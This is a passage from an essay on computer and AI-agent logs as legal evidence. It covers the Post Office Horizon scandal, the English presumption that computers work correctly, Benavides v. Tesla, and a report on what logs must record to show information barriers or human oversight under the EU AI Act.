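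The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party alleging that generative AI had fabricated an item would first need evidence of fabrication, and pointing out that logs are easy to fake would not be enough. If it produced that evidence, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Courts can give a computer record far too much weight. The worst British example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office.

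Subpostmasters run local post office branches and are mostly self-employed. The Horizon computer system recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall and often prosecuted the case itself. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years, a rise from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50. The rise could mean that the new system was detecting more theft or that it was reporting shortfalls that did not exist. A single defendant in a local court would have had difficulty noticing the pattern.

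In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop a branch's terminals from sharing transactions properly, so a transfer recorded on one terminal might not appear on another.

The Post Office had also long denied that anyone could remotely change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff had done this, and Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence. Fraser found that staff could insert transactions that looked as if the subpostmaster had made them.

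Much of the evidence about faults came from Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which its engineers described problems and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing it. This record of the system's failures was important in discrediting Horizon's accounts, but most defendants had never seen it. Someone disputing an agent's log should ask for the harness's bug reports and incident records, as well as the entries about the disputed action.

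A hash chain would not have prevented these injustices, because it would have protected false balances and engineers' insertions like any other entries.

### The English presumption about computers

Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That included showing that nobody had used the computer improperly, as a peer explained in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions could fail over these technical requirements. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69.

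A presumption that computers work correctly replaced section 69. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums it up as "'the computer is always right', unless someone can show it is not". A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed is often inside a system that the accuser controls. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) notes that the problem also affects payment disputes. The position in civil cases is less clear. Mayer Brown reports that no presumption replaced the equivalent civil provision when Parliament repealed it in 1995.

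Efforts at reform have moved slowly. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026, peers debated an amendment that would have restored section 69. In March they debated another that would have abolished the presumption and let a court use computer evidence only under one of these conditions:

- Nobody challenges it.
- The court considers that nobody could reasonably challenge it.
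- The court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Hansard records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long supported the subpostmasters, expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, did not have computer evidence on its agenda, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). Members agreed that their rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also a common-law rule, so new procedural rules may do more to help people challenge a system than to remove the presumption.

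The practical argument for the presumption is that nearly every case now involves computers, and courts cannot hear an expert on each till receipt. Lord Arbuthnot replied that other countries demand more and their courts still function. He cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

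Bringing back section 69 might not help much either. A Fujitsu employee who knew nothing of a fault could have honestly stated that Horizon was working. Baroness Kidron, another peer in the March debate, asked a more useful question: how could someone harmed by a computer error make their case without proper access to the system? (Hansard also records the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office system that ran on floppy disks. The Post Office was opposing it.)

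### When one side holds the data

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows why access to a record matters even when the record is good. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

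Shortly after the crash, the car sent Tesla data that included video. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data they wanted. A forensic expert working for them recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla's servers were found to have received a copy. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. The Associated Press reported at the time of the verdict that Tesla had told the jury it made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there.

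In August 2025 the jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. Tesla's total liability was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Even with the recovered data, the jury had to decide whether Autopilot was defective, whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, and how much blame belonged to a driver who had looked away. But the data gave the plaintiffs much more evidence about what the system detected than they would otherwise have had.

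They were fortunate that the car survived and that an expert could read its computer. The seller in the refund dispute has no comparable machine to examine, because the harness runs on the retailer's servers. If the retailer denied ever having a log, an outside checkpoint would at least show that one had existed.

### The category and the relation

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a July 2026 technical report by Jeroen Janssen, sets out what a log must contain to answer a legal question, assuming the court has the whole log and believes it. Janssen limits the argument to yes-or-no questions about particular events, so it does not cover questions such as whether a system is fair.

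A record E answers a question D if there is some procedure f that gives the right answer from the record in every case within the question's scope:

f(E) = the truth about D

If histories with different answers leave the same record, no procedure can determine the answer from that record, as in Zhao's proofs about missing emails. Janssen concludes that the record must include the legal category of the events and the relation between them that the answer depends on.

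| Legal question | Category the record needs | Relation the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The content was protected, and the channel led outside | The content went through that channel |
| Could a human have intervened? | The person had authority to stop the action | The person had a usable period of time before it took effect |
| Did an information barrier hold? | The source was restricted, and the recipient was on the other side of the barrier | The message drew on the source |
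| Was delegated authority valid? | The permission covered this type of action | Nobody had revoked it, and it was in force at that moment |

Janssen's main example concerns an information barrier, which keeps confidential information about a deal away from a firm's traders. Agent A may read documents in the deal room. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. A basic log might contain these two entries (the details here are invented):

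```
10:02  agent A  read  deal-room/offer.pdf       permitted
10:20  agent B  send  message to trading desk   permitted
```

In one history, agent A passed the offer price to agent B, which put it in the message. In another, agent B was summarising public news and had no contact with agent A. The firm breached the barrier only in the first history, but both leave the same two log entries. A rule that checks each action separately will approve every action in both.

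One solution is to label the document when agent A reads it and copy the label to everything produced from it. If the message to the traders has the label, the log links the message to the document. The log must also identify the deal room as a restricted source and the trading desk as a forbidden recipient, or a reader will not know that the link matters.

Under a stricter definition, the barrier holds only if agent B would have sent the same message had the confidential document been different. Testing this requires comparing at least two runs. An investigator could replay the run with an altered document, although random variation affects all reruns of a model.

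Labels can also get lost. Janssen lists several routes they may not cover, including summaries that drop the link to their source, information inside the model itself, and a person who reads one screen and types into another. If agent A's summary only advised caution about a company's shares, that advice could reach the traders without the label.

Janssen claims only that the category and the relation are necessary, so a log that has both may still be false or incomplete. The claim is close to true by definition, like Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields. Janssen acknowledges that it would be trivial if the logs in use already contained this information. The claim is most useful as a design check, because a firm can list the legal questions it expects and see which ones it could answer from its log.

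Labels in a log also need some scepticism. In the refund dispute, the retailer could label the manager's 9:00 permission "approval of refund". The label would supply the category and make the log easier to search, but it would record only the retailer's side of the argument over what counts as approval.

### Logs as proof of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 12 separately requires logging, and Janssen argues that a log can satisfy that requirement and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have intervened.

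Imagine an agent that ranks job applicants and sends rejections. The log shows a ranking at 11:00:00, a rejection at 11:00:03 and a field that reads "human oversight: enabled". To judge whether a person could have stopped this rejection, an examiner would need to know:

1. who was on duty and had authority to stop it;
2. when the proposed rejection appeared on that person's screen;
3. how long the person had before the email went out;
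4. whether the stop control worked at the time.

Effective oversight of that rejection seems very unlikely with only three seconds available, whatever the field records. If the log showed a delay of two hours and a recruiter with the right authority, it would support the claim that someone could have intervened, but it would not show that the recruiter understood the ranking or was willing to disagree with it. Training records, interviews and observation would be better evidence of that. The number of rankings that recruiters changed would also help, although a low number might mean either that the rankings were good or that nobody examined them.

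Janssen does not claim that Article 14 requires any particular log format, or that a better log would be enough to comply. The register of claims attached to the report lists the argument about Articles 12 and 14 as defensible but contestable. A company could reasonably answer that it can prove oversight with staff rotas, drills and testimony, none of which has to be in the log.

As of the July version, Janssen had planned an experiment to test the criterion but had not yet recruited anyone. Three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases with "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". The first panel would see only the actions, times and permissions. The second would also see how events were connected, and the third would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial.

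The design would show whether richer logs help people who have no other evidence, but not how much they help a court, which can also hear witnesses. Adding a panel that received the basic log and a few witness statements would make the test more relevant to litigation.

### How courts decide on imperfect records

Lawyers may find these requirements too demanding, because courts have always decided cases on incomplete records. In the refund dispute, the manager can testify about what the 9:00 permission was meant to cover. The seller can demand the retailer's internal messages and obtain the payment company's records. A judge can interpret the word "approve" in the contract, which a log cannot do. If the message to the trading desk contained the exact unannounced offer price, a judge could infer that it came from the deal room even though no label recorded the link.

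Courts also do not need certainty. In a civil case, the seller generally only has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Zhao's examiner may return "undecidable", but a court has to reach a result. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

Judges can also hold missing evidence against whoever should have produced it. In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith did not produce them, the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. A retailer that deleted its log after receiving the seller's complaint might face a similar inference.

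These arguments show that a log does not have to answer every question alone, but they are a weaker reason to accept poor logs. Subpostmasters testified that they had not taken the money, but courts relied on the computer records instead. Disclosure helped them only after many convictions and a very expensive civil case. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed a forensic expert and waited six years for a verdict, and few people would do that in a dispute over €900.

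Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits adverse inferences. A court may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the party was merely careless, the court can still take milder steps to repair the harm. The rule applies only to information that a party should have preserved but lost. If a harness never recorded approvals, there was no record to lose, so its owner may be better off than an owner who kept a log and deleted it.

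As agents do more of the work, testimony can fill fewer gaps in the record. A lawyer can ask an employee why they issued a refund. If an agent issued it, the manager may know nothing about it, the engineer can explain only how the system generally works, and the agent's own explanation is unreliable. The original record therefore matters more than it did when people took the same actions.

Legislators sometimes decide in advance who should lose when the record is inadequate. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider's record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer did. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court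 must presume the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. Neither law covers the seller's claim against the retailer, so the seller would probably have to prove the breach unless their contract put that burden on the retailer.
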